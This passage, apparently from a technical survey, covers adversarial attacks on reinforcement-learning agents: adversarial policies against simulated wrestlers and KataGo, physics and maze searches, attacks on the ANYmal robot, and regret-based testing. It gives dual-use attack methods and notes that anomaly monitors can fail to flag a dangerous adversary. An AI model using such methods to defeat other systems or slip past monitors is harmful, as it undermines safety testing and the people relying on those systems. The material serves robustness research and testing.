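The runner had presumably never met a blocker that lay on the ground, so perhaps any opponent that unfamiliar would have beaten it. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two more opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Both behave very differently from the opponents the victims met in training, and neither was trained against them.

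In You Shall Not Pass and both Sumo games, these opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time. Unfamiliar observations alone therefore did not defeat most victims, and the adversary's advantage came from finding the specific ones that did.

The evidence is strongest in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner copes with the unusual observations produced by a limp blocker. It is weaker in Sumo Humans, because a limp humanoid falls over and loses under the rules whatever the victim does. In Kick and Defend, the two controls won between 30 and 50 per cent of episodes. A motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so that figure includes both ordinary misses and any that occurred because the strange goalkeeper confused the kicker.

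Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the victim network's activations during normal games, then measured how probable its activations were against each opponent. Activations against the adversary were the least probable, but only slightly less probable than those against the random opponent, even though the adversary won far more often. This suggests that a monitor that looks only for unusual activations would struggle to distinguish a dangerous opponent from a harmlessly odd one.

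*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) makes a similar comparison by attacking models that predict the next move in a chess game, using only legal moves. One attacker picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the legal move the model considers least likely, which leads to unfamiliar positions without aiming at an error. A third moves at random. Comparing the first two attackers shows how much aiming at an error adds, and the same design would work for any victim with a list of legal moves.

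### Fine-tuning the runner

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 per cent, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against a mixture of the two worked better, though the normal blocker won 57 per cent of episodes, up from 48 per cent before the extra training.

Gleave and colleagues next trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners. These won at least as often as the first had, but in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over them. The fine-tuning seems to have removed the confusion, which is some progress, but left a physical weakness.

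### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated wrestlers were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried the attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

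KataGo's network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches possible continuations, and the number of *visits* is the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, it plays at about professional level. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

A randomly initialised adversary would lose every game to such a player, which would make learning difficult. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weaker versions of KataGo, moved to later versions as it improved, and then gradually gave the victim more search. The adversary also searches, using the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. This requires querying the network on arbitrary positions but not reading its weights.

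A game of Go ends when both players pass, and Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by leading KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in force. After its last move, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo passing too early, the adversary lost every game. They then repeated the attack against the patched program and produced a second adversary with a quite different strategy.

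### The ring

The second adversary wins in three stages:

1. It places a small group of its own stones and lets KataGo surround them. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring, which gives the strategy the name "cyclic attack".
2. It surrounds the ring from outside.
3. It fills the empty points next to the ring until it can capture the whole ring at once.

KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, for instance by capturing some of the stones around it, but it does not treat the ring as in danger. For most of the game it predicts a win with over 99 per cent confidence, and the prediction often collapses only one move before the capture, when the loss is already too large to make up.

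| KataGo's search, visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates each come from 50 games, so they are uncertain by ten points or more. More search helps somewhat, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen the wrong move there with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it chose correctly in eight of the ten. The final adversary had trained against deeper search and set longer traps. In five positions from its games against a victim with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

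This attack took much more computation than the ones on robots. Training took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Simple scripted opponents served as a control and showed that, as with the robots, odd play alone was rarely enough. The best script, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, won 45 per cent of its games as White against KataGo without search. None of the scripts worked well against the patched version, or once KataGo used four or more visits.

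### Could people do it?

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and over about 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Anyone who assumed that higher-ranked players always beat lower-ranked ones would have missed KataGo's weakness.

People can also copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot available on the server, and won again after giving it the very large advantage of nine stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each was running at 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack on several other programs.

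The trained adversary transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it kept predicting the wrong moves. The human had learned the idea behind the attack and could adapt it. A trained adversary's low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that another victim is safe.

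### Defended programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the defended program, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. In the first, the victim and adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the attack worked only because the ring was too big for a convolutional network to take in, the transformer should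 have resisted it.

| Defended program | Victim's visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

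Each row shows a different adversary, and all but the first used some form of ring. The first found a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids this. Training this adversary took 6 per cent as much computation as training the victim, though it did less well against deeper search.

The nine rounds gave some protection. At 256 visits, each retrained victim quickly learned to beat the previous round's adversary in more than 95 per cent of games. The new adversary, which won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But the victims had learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. The variants that still beat them differed in ways that hardly matter to a human player, such as the size of the inner group of stones.

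Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to block a fixed attack but not the whole class of attacks. Over their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. Because the transformer failed too, they suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself may learn a flawed way of judging groups because none of its opponents exploits the flaw.

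The newest victim in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show how a current version of KataGo would fare. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still gives the original KataGo attack as the leading example in its survey of attacks on multi-agent policies. It also describes MADRID, an alternative that needs less compute and searches for situations in which a policy errs without training an adversary.

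### What access to the victim adds

A developer can give the adversary access to the victim's internal state as well as a copy of the victim to play against. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained adversaries that observed this state at every step. Gradients are of little direct use here because they would have to pass through the game itself. Instead, the adversary received the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of the state's value, the activations of its last hidden layer, or all three as extra inputs.

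Casper and colleagues attacked 20 victims, each trained for 50 million steps, in a simulated football game where each agent controls a whole team. Adversaries that saw the victim's hidden activations did as well after 5 million steps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. Seeing action probabilities and value estimates without the activations also clearly helped, but less.

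The victim computes all of these numbers from the same images that the adversary sees, so a black-box adversary could in principle learn to predict them. The main benefit of white-box access is that the adversary doesn't have to. The result also means that 50 million steps of black-box training did not produce anything close to a worst-case adversary. A white-box adversary needs the extra inputs whenever it plays, so it is more useful to developers than to intruders. Casper and colleagues also trained victims against white-box adversaries, on a simulated runner, and found no clear improvement over training against black-box ones.

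### Bystanders and unseen victims

The other agent does not have to be an opponent. Lim and Soh (*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained a robot to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The human could affect the robot only by being seen. The robot received exact positions instead of images, so poor perception could not explain any failure.

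Lim and Soh trained five robots beside a human who moved at random, then trained three adversarial humans against each robot. Every robot scored close to the maximum of 6 with the random human, but some adversaries drove the average score below zero, usually by loitering near a corner, at which point the robot froze for the rest of the episode. This is evidence against the idea that only victims with high-dimensional observations are vulnerable.

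The adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained against. One robot's return fell by 6.05 when it was paired with an adversary trained against another robot, and in some pairings the transferred adversary did more damage than the one trained against the victim. An attacker could therefore train an adversary against their own robot and use it against someone else's. Transfer was uneven, so a tester who reuses adversaries trained against other robots should try many of them.

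*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this to environments with several parties, where the attacker controls agents that are neither the victim's teammates nor its opponents. Retraining the victim helped only partly, even though its developer was assumed to know about the attack and the number of adversarial agents. In one test, retrained victims scored 0.44 under attack and 0.82 without it.

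### Is the test fair?

The runner beat the random and lifeless opponents almost every time, even though it had not trained against them. This partly answers a developer who might object that nobody trains a runner to face an opponent lying on the ground, so the failure shows little more than a gap in training.

In game theory, a perfect policy for a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a guaranteed minimum result against every opponent, including unfamiliar ones. In Go, a perfect policy would win at least half its games if it played each colour equally often. KataGo at 4,096 visits won under 3 per cent of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a perfect policy, and developers often rely on self-play for this kind of robustness.

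Go is too large a game for anyone to expect perfect play, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses somewhere. This one is serious because amateurs can beat the same adversary without special preparation. Lack of exposure doesn't explain the later results, because the defended versions of KataGo had trained on rings and still lost to new variants.

The developer would have a better case with the box-carrying robot, because the random human in training had covered only part of the available space. When Lim and Soh trained new robots beside a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, and so covered more of the space, the average return stayed above 5.2 in every pairing they tested. They do not state whether they trained fresh adversaries against the new robots, which would have been a stricter test. Even if the gap in training fully explains the freezing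 and helps the developer choose a remedy, a robot that stops working because someone is standing in a corner is not ready for use around people.

The objection is strongest outside zero-sum games. A pedestrian who keeps stepping into the road can hold up any careful driver, so a car that loses return to such a pedestrian may still be driving well. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games for this reason. In other settings, the tester has to find out how well a good policy could do against the same adversary. This is easy for the box-carrying robot, which could have ignored the human and finished the job. For the car, the tester would have to train or write a better driving policy and test it against the same pedestrian.

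## Attacking by changing the environment's layout or physics

An adversary can also cause a failure by changing the environment, without using another agent. It can move a wall, make a road slippery, load extra weight onto a robot or start the robot in an awkward pose. The adversary again doesn't tamper with the victim's commands or observations. As with the pedestrian in the road, a failure counts against the victim only if a better policy could have coped with the same conditions.

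### The search loop

To find harmful environments, a tester with a simulator repeats a loop:

1. Choose which parameters may change and how far. They could be the positions of walls, the starting state, the masses of a robot's limbs, the friction of the floor or pushes from outside.
2. Pick a value for each parameter and build that environment.
3. Run the fixed victim in it, several times if chance affects the result.
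4. Score the runs.
5. Use the scores to pick the next values, and return to step 2.

Some searches fix the parameters for a whole episode, while others let the adversary change them during the episode, for example by pushing a robot harder whenever it lifts a foot. In the second case, the adversary faces the same kind of decision problem as an adversary that alters actions.

The score in step 4 has to distinguish near falls from runs where the robot stays steady. If a fall scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the search has no guidance until it finds its first fall by chance. Scoring the robot's largest tilt lets the search favor a 20-degree tilt over a 2-degree one.

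### What ordinary changes do

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) measured how well policies cope with ordinary, non-adversarial variation in six simulated control tasks. They drew each physical parameter at random, either from a moderate range around its default or from an extreme range on either side of that. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the default motor power was 0.75, the moderate range was 0.60 to 0.90, and the extreme range was 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10. They varied its density and friction in the same way.

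The table gives success rates, averaged over five runs, for PPO policies with a simple feed-forward network. The two robots succeeded if they walked 20 metres.

| Task | Default physics | Within the training range | Beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mountain Car | 100% | 84% | 90% |
| Half-Cheetah | 97% | 95% | 39% |
| Hopper | 86% | 40% | 10% |
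| Average of all six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |

The middle column shows results for policies trained and tested on the moderate range. The last column shows the geometric mean of the results from three tests. Policies trained on the default physics are tested on the moderate range and, separately, on the extreme range, and policies trained on the moderate range are tested on the extreme range.

Training on varied physics was therefore enough for good results on similar physics in most tasks, but clearly not in Hopper. Beyond that range, the two robots failed most of the time, even though no attacker had chosen the changes. The size of the drop is weak evidence of how policies would do in the real world, because Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default physics would struggle in the moderate range and fail in the extreme one.

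In Mountain Car, where a car has to climb a hill, policies did better when the environment's parameters were outside the training range than when they were within it. The extreme range included many light cars with strong engines, which make the task easier. The size of a parameter change is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and a tester who samples only large changes may end up with easy environments.

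### Failures that an average hides

If the victim fails in 1 environment in 10,000, its average success rate is 99.99 per cent. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the failure is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, and a tester needs around 30,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. In general, if a fraction p of environments causes failure, a tester needs about 1/p random tests on average to find the first failure, and about 3/p for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

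*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that random testing can entirely miss a trained agent's rare failures, and that it sometimes was not enough even with as much computation as training had used. An adversarial search can do much better because it uses the result of each test to choose the next.

A failure found this way does not reveal how common such failures are, because the search deliberately looked in dangerous places. The tester can correct for this by weighting each failure. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the formula:

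failure rate ≈ average over all runs of [1 if the run failed, otherwise 0] × p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of environment x in normal use and q(x) is the probability with which the tester sampled it. Suppose icy corners make up 0.1 per cent of normal driving, and the tester runs half of 1,000 tests on them. If 50 of those 500 runs fail, each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need hundreds of thousands of runs for an equally precise estimate.

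The estimate is unreliable if the search has missed a kind of failure. A single failure among the 500 runs on ordinary roads would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate more than twentyfold. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues address this with a method that combines exploration with optimisation to find different kinds of failure and estimate their rate.

The rate matters much less for tampering than for accidents, because an adversary who knows about the 1 environment in 10,000 can create it on purpose.

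### How many runs each search needs

The last column below shows how many runs each kind of search would need if the tester could change ten parameters and ran the victim five times in each environment to average out chance.

| Search | Environments tried | Runs in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 1/p to find the first failure | 50,000 if p is 1 in 10,000 |
| Gradient estimation | 2 per parameter for each step | 100 per step, or 3,000 for 30 steps |
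| Evolutionary | Candidates per generation × generations | 3,000 for 20 candidates and 30 generations |
| Learned adversary | One or more per training episode | Often thousands to millions |

Random search is the simplest method and serves as the control for the others. If the failures in the example happen every time, random search could use one run per environment, which would reduce the total to 10,000 runs.

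Gradient estimation by *finite differences* raises and lowers one parameter at a time by a small amount, runs the victim both times and compares the scores. The differences show which way to move all the parameters together. With d parameters, each step requires running the victim in 2d environments. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to attack images, where each of the 7,056 pixels is a parameter and one estimate takes 14,112 queries. They reduced this to roughly 1,200 to 6,000 queries by moving outward from the pixels that mattered most to the neighbouring ones. Most physics searches have far fewer parameters, but a small change in friction may affect the score less than chance does. Using the same random seed for both runs reduces this noise.

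An evolutionary search keeps the most harmful environments of each generation and makes small random changes to them. It needs no gradient, so it suits discrete layout choices, such as whether a wall is present. A learned adversary takes the most computation, but once trained it can respond to what the victim is doing, and the tester can reuse it from new starting states without another search.

These methods beat random search only if the victim also scores poorly in environments close to the ones where it fails. If it walks perfectly at every friction value outside one narrow band, the scores outside the band don't indicate where the band is, and a guided search can do worse than a random one by staying in the wrong area.

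### Changing masses and roads

Pan and colleagues also attacked the physics of three simulated tasks. They altered the mass and inertia of the robot's body parts in Half-Cheetah (32 parameters) and Hopper (20 parameters), and the road friction and bumps in TORCS (10 parameters). No parameter could change by more than 10 per cent. The Half-Cheetah and Hopper agents used continuous actions, and the TORCS driving agent used discrete ones.

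In this targeted attack, the adversary chose a state, such as the robot lying on its back or the car off the road, and looked for physics that would put the victim in that state after t steps. One search method tried random changes. The other used DDPG to train an adversary that proposed a change, let the victim run for t steps, and received a reward of 1/distance, where distance was measured from the victim's final state to the target.

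| Task | Distance to target, random search | Distance to target, learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS | 25.02 | 22.75 |

On Hopper, the learned search reached the target almost exactly. It ended 27 per cent closer than random search on Half-Cheetah, but only 9 per cent closer in TORCS. Each distance combines all the numbers in a state, so a distance of 22.75 has no plain physical meaning, and distances cannot be compared across tasks. There is also no run with unchanged physics to show how close the victim comes to the target without an attack. Both searches had the same 10 per cent limit, but a fair comparison of efficiency would also require the same number of runs.

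Pan and colleagues' Hopper attack still needed strikingly small changes, at most 10 per cent to each parameter. Packer and colleagues' moderate range let density vary by 25 per cent and motor power by 20 per cent. However, Pan and colleagues' adversary could change each body part separately and so make the robot top-heavy, whereas a change in overall density leaves the balance much the same.

### Simple mazes that defeat a good navigator

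The best-known example for discrete actions is the search over mazes in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues. The agents navigated procedurally generated mazes from a first-person view and, on average, did about as well as people. By searching over the structure of the maze, Ruderman and colleagues found mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal at all.

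Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, which makes the result hard to dismiss. Failures only in huge, winding mazes would show little, since anyone might get lost in them. The simple mazes may have caused trouble because the generator seldom produced them. Ruderman and colleagues suspected that the training environments contained biases of this kind, which average performance over the same environments can't reveal.

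Mazes that made one agent fail also made other agents fail, including ones with quite different network architectures, so a tester can save work by reusing them. This suggests that the weakness came from something the agents shared, such as their training mazes, and that changing the architecture alone would not remove it.

### Toppling a four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) carried out the most thorough attack on a real machine. They attacked two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first was a basic policy that could not see the terrain. The second, by Miki and colleagues, could see the terrain and had been part of the winning entry in a robot competition held underground.

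The adversary attacked the basic policy by pushing the robot's body sideways, forwards or backwards with up to 100 newtons in each direction while the robot walked on flat ground. Shi and colleagues compared this with four standard tests within the same limit: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions, and a single 0.2-second impact. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials of the standard tests, but the learned adversary made it fall every time.

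Zero falls in 1,000 trials rules out a failure rate much above 0.3 per cent, but only under those random pushes. The adversary could change direction more often than the standard tests did, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of good aim from that of quick changes. A control with random pushes that change just as fast would separate them.

Shi and colleagues trained the adversary with a penalty for every step the robot stayed up and small rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. When they used the negative of the victim's reward instead, the adversary failed to topple the robot and learned to make it walk at the wrong speed with larger torques. The small rewards let the adversary learn from near misses, which a search needs. Training took 240 iterations with all the small rewards, 650 without those for tilting and shaking, and 720 without the one for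 overloading the motors.

The stronger policy needed a combined attack. The adversary could change three things, all within narrow limits:

- the walking commands, by up to 0.5 metres or 0.5 radians per second
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3 degrees
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons

Any two of the forces, the orientation error and the commands were enough to make the robot fall, but none was enough alone. Only the forces are part of the environment's physics. The orientation error is an observation perturbation, and the commands are instructions given to the victim.

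In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. It turned the robot at the edge of a flight of stairs before attacking, but skipped the turn on flat ground. A search over only stairs or only pushes would have missed this combination.

### What the hardware tests showed

Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately on the real robot, so they tested only false orientation readings and malicious commands on it. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, and an early stop protected it from the fall. When they reduced the maximum error to 2 degrees, it stayed upright. The simulator had predicted both results, which is good evidence that it captured a real weakness in the policy, but no hardware test confirmed the force attacks.

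The 3-degree limit was also realistic, because the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much on an ordinary indoor floor, and the error tends to grow on rough or slippery ground. Natural errors do not usually coincide with bad commands in the worst possible order, so a fall is far less likely in normal use than under attack.

People were poor at finding the weakness by hand. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the basic policy in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and alter its commands, and only three succeeded. The fastest of them took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary that saw no joint readings and changed its attack only five times a second. Developers who test a robot by hand without making it fall therefore learn fairly little about its worst case.

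Shi and colleagues made the stronger policy more robust by continuing its training in simulation, with a 5 per cent chance that it would meet the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot withstood the new attacks while an operator also disturbed it. Retraining barely affected how accurately the robot followed speed commands, changing the error by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four types of terrain.

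Retraining against an adversary did not fully protect the basic policy. Shi and colleagues first retrained it against an adversary that could push towards one side only. A new adversary that could push both ways toppled the retrained policy, mostly with pushes towards the side that the first had not used. Training with random forces of up to 100 newtons helped a policy withstand larger pushes, but a learned adversary within the same limit still toppled it.

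### Searching for regret instead of failure

A search that minimises the victim's return can easily succeed by building an environment where every policy fails, for example by walling off the goal or making the floor too slippery to stand on. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* that even random combinations of tasks and levels are often unsolvable. Their method, ATLAS, searches for combinations that are hard but solvable and trains agents on them.

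One way to avoid unsolvable environments is to maximise *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the victim's:

regret = V*(start) − V^π(start), both in the altered environment

| Maze | Victim's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short and simple | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Long and winding | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The first two mazes rank equally in a search for the lowest return, but a search for the highest regret selects the second, where the victim has the most room to improve.

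V* is usually unknown, but any other policy's return is a lower bound on it. If a second policy scores 8 in a maze where the victim scores 0, the regret is at least 8, apart from sampling error. A search using this bound may miss solvable mazes that both policies fail, but it won't count an impossible maze as the victim's failure.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) shows why regret also helps with rare failures. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal, for example by heading for the corner where the goal used to be. If the goal is outside the corner in only 1 training environment in 10,000, a policy that always goes to the corner gets nearly the best possible average return, so training that approximately maximises the average can produce it. A policy that minimises its worst regret has to do well in those rare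 environments too, because the adversary will choose them.

In grid-world experiments, agents trained on high-regret environments misgeneralised less than agents trained on random ones, but the regret-based methods did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In both 2025 papers, the agent keeps training during the search. A tester can use the same search on a finished policy by keeping the victim's weights fixed.

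### Checking that the altered task is solvable

A tester who has found a failure still needs to show that another policy could have succeeded. There are three practical ways to do this, and in each, a successful attempt is more informative than a failed one.

For a maze or another small discrete task, a planner can determine whether the task is solvable. Starting from the victim's first square, it marks every square the victim could reach in one move, then in two, and so on. The maze is solvable if the planner marks the goal within the time limit, and impossible if it runs out of new squares first. For a walking robot, a planner can search for a sequence of motor commands that keeps the robot upright. Finding one proves that the robot can stay upright from that starting state under that set of pushes, but a failed search may just mean that the planner was too weak.

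A planner usually has more information than the victim. Suppose ten identical corridors lead from the start, the goal is at the end of one, and there is time to explore three. The planner always succeeds because it has the map. If the goal's position is random, a policy that has to search for it can succeed at most 30 per cent of the time, so 30 per cent is the fair standard for the victim.

A person can attempt the same task from the victim's camera view, with the same controls and time limit. This works well for mazes and driving but badly for a robot with twelve joints. Several people should try, since one person might fail from inexperience.

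The third way is to train a new policy, or keep training a copy of the victim, in the altered environment. This suits continuous control, where planners and people have the most trouble. For example, the retrained ANYmal policy stayed upright under attacks held to the same limits as those that had toppled the original, so the original's falls were avoidable. If the adversary responds to the victim, the new policy has to face the adversary itself rather than a recording of its pushes, because pushes timed for one robot's steps may be mistimed for another's.

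A policy trained on a single maze can memorise the route, so its success shows that the maze can be solved but not that a general navigator could have solved it. To check whether one could, the tester can train a policy on many mazes of the same kind, leaving out the one that caused the failure. Packer and colleagues' design allows a similar check for physics, because they also trained policies on the extreme range. If those policies succeed there, the other policies' drop in performance was largely avoidable.

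### Checking that the change could happen

A solvable environment may still be irrelevant if the victim will never encounter it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-newton push on a 50-kilogram robot. They also limited how fast an attack could change, because an unconstrained adversary tends to switch between extreme values at every step, unlike real sensor errors. The best source for such limits is data recorded from the machine in use, such as their measurements of orientation errors.

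Limiting each parameter separately can still allow unlikely combinations. In Pan and colleagues' Half-Cheetah attack, each of the 32 masses and inertias may plausibly be off by 10 per cent. But if the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance that all 32 are in the harmful direction is about 1 in 4 billion. If one batch of heavy material affects every part, their errors will be correlated, and the tester should change the parameters together in the search.

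An intruder who tampers with the environment can change only what they can reach. Pan and colleagues consider attacks on physics more realistic than attacks on observations, because someone can spread gravel on a road without access to the car's software. That person can choose where the gravel goes but can't adjust the mass of each wheel.

Once a failure has passed both checks, the tester can undo the changes one at a time and rerun the victim. If the robot still falls after the tester has reset 30 of the 32 numbers, the remaining two changes are enough to cause the fall, and a fault in two parts is much easier to imagine than one in all of them. The tester can then shrink the remaining changes, as Shi and colleagues did between 3 and 2 degrees, to estimate how much error this victim can tolerate.

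## Finding out whether the state or the policy is at fault

Suppose an adversary interferes with a walking robot's commands for two seconds, and the robot falls a second after the interference stops. The robot may already have been tipping too far for any controller to save it, in which case it needs stronger motors or better-protected commands. Or the policy may have made a wrong move when a better one could have kept the robot walking, in which case the policy needs to be improved.

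### Splitting the loss

Let s be the state the victim would have been in without the attack, and s′ the state it is in when the attack stops. In any state, the victim's value is the best possible value minus a gap:

V^π(s) = V*(s) − gap(s)

This gap is the regret from the search for harmful environments, measured from the current state onwards. Subtracting the same equation for s′ gives

V^π(s) − V^π(s′) = [V*(s) − V*(s′)] + [gap(s′) − gap(s)]

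The left side is the victim's loss. The first bracket is the part due to the state, since even the best policy would lose this much by being in s′ instead of s. The second bracket is how much further the victim falls short of the best policy in s′ than in s, and this part is due to the victim's policy.

| | Without the attack | After the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible value, V* | 10 | 9 | −1.0 |
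| Victim's value, V^π | 9.5 | 3 | −6.5 |
| Gap | 0.5 | 6 | +5.5 |

Of the 6.5 points the victim loses here, 1.0 belongs to the state and 5.5 to the policy.

Both states must have the same number of steps left. If the tester compares s′ with the state before the attack began, the passing of time will look like damage. The tester should count rewards lost during the attack separately and add them to the total.

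The policy's part of the loss can be negative. Suppose V* falls from 10 in s to 2 in s′, while the victim's value falls from 6 to 2. The victim loses 4 points, with 8 attributed to the state and −4 to the policy, because the victim's value was 4 points below V* in s but equals V* in s′. Since the policy's part can be negative, points are safer to report than percentages.

In the grid with the mud and the pit, we can divide each loss exactly between the state and the policy. When the adversary forces the victim down in column 3, the victim walks into the pit and loses 21 points. A perfect controller would have stepped back up and lost only 2, so the policy is at fault for the other 19. When the adversary forces the victim into the mud, the victim loses 6 points, but a perfect controller would have lost the same 6, so this attack reveals no flaw in the policy.

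Many robot tasks either succeed or fail. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, V^π is the victim's *recoverability*, the probability that it still completes its task after the interference stops, and the split is measured in percentage points. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) compares a driving policy's recoverability with the best that an edited version of the policy could achieve. It finds that version by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions, but it switches actions only in states where recovery is still under way.

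### Estimating the best possible value

Testers rarely know V*, but the return that any other controller achieves from s′ is a lower bound on V*(s′), as it is in an altered environment.

A second controller's results can put a minimum on the policy's share of the loss if the tester has an upper limit for V*(s), which is 100 per cent for success rates. Suppose the victim succeeds from 95 per cent of the undisturbed states and 30 per cent of the attacked ones, and the second controller succeeds from 85 per cent of the attacked ones. The best possible policy would then lose at most 15 points from the attack, so at least 50 of the victim's 65 lost points are due to its policy. If the second controller fails as often as the victim, the tester learns little, since both may be poor.

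Researchers in AI planning, where programs search for sequences of actions in an explicit model of a problem, have built this idea into automatic tests. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) counts a state as a bug only if some other policy does better from it. Any plan from that state that beats the victim confirms a bug. If the victim already matches an optimistic bound on V*, the state is not a bug. When actions have uncertain results, a single failure may be bad luck. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, by Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, extends the approach to such problems.

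A tester can sometimes convict a policy without a second controller. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, look for pairs of cases in which the victim solves the harder one and fails the easier one. The best policy does at least as well in the easier case as in the harder one, and at least as well in the harder one as the victim did. Therefore

gap(easier) ≥ V^π(harder) − V^π(easier)

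If a victim balances a pole for 200 steps from a lean of 8 degrees but only 50 steps from 4 degrees, its gap at 4 degrees is at least 150 steps. *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, applied this method to a cart-pole policy and found over 100 such bugs.

*Gimitest* reduces the pole's angle to make a case easier, but this doesn't always work. If the pole is leaning left and swinging back to the right, a smaller lean can make it overshoot further. The comparison is most reliable when the pole starts at rest.

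Training methods that seek out high-regret environments also have to work without V*, and *TRACED* (2025) describes the substitutes they use. One of them, positive value loss, averages how much better the agent did than its own value estimates predicted. This measure is poorly suited to a victim that has finished training, because a victim that assigns s′ a high value and then fails has done worse than predicted. The measure may therefore be close to zero where the gap is largest.

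### States the victim visits, could visit, and could never visit

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave early evidence that a policy's gap can grow sharply just outside its usual path. They sort states by how an agent could get there:

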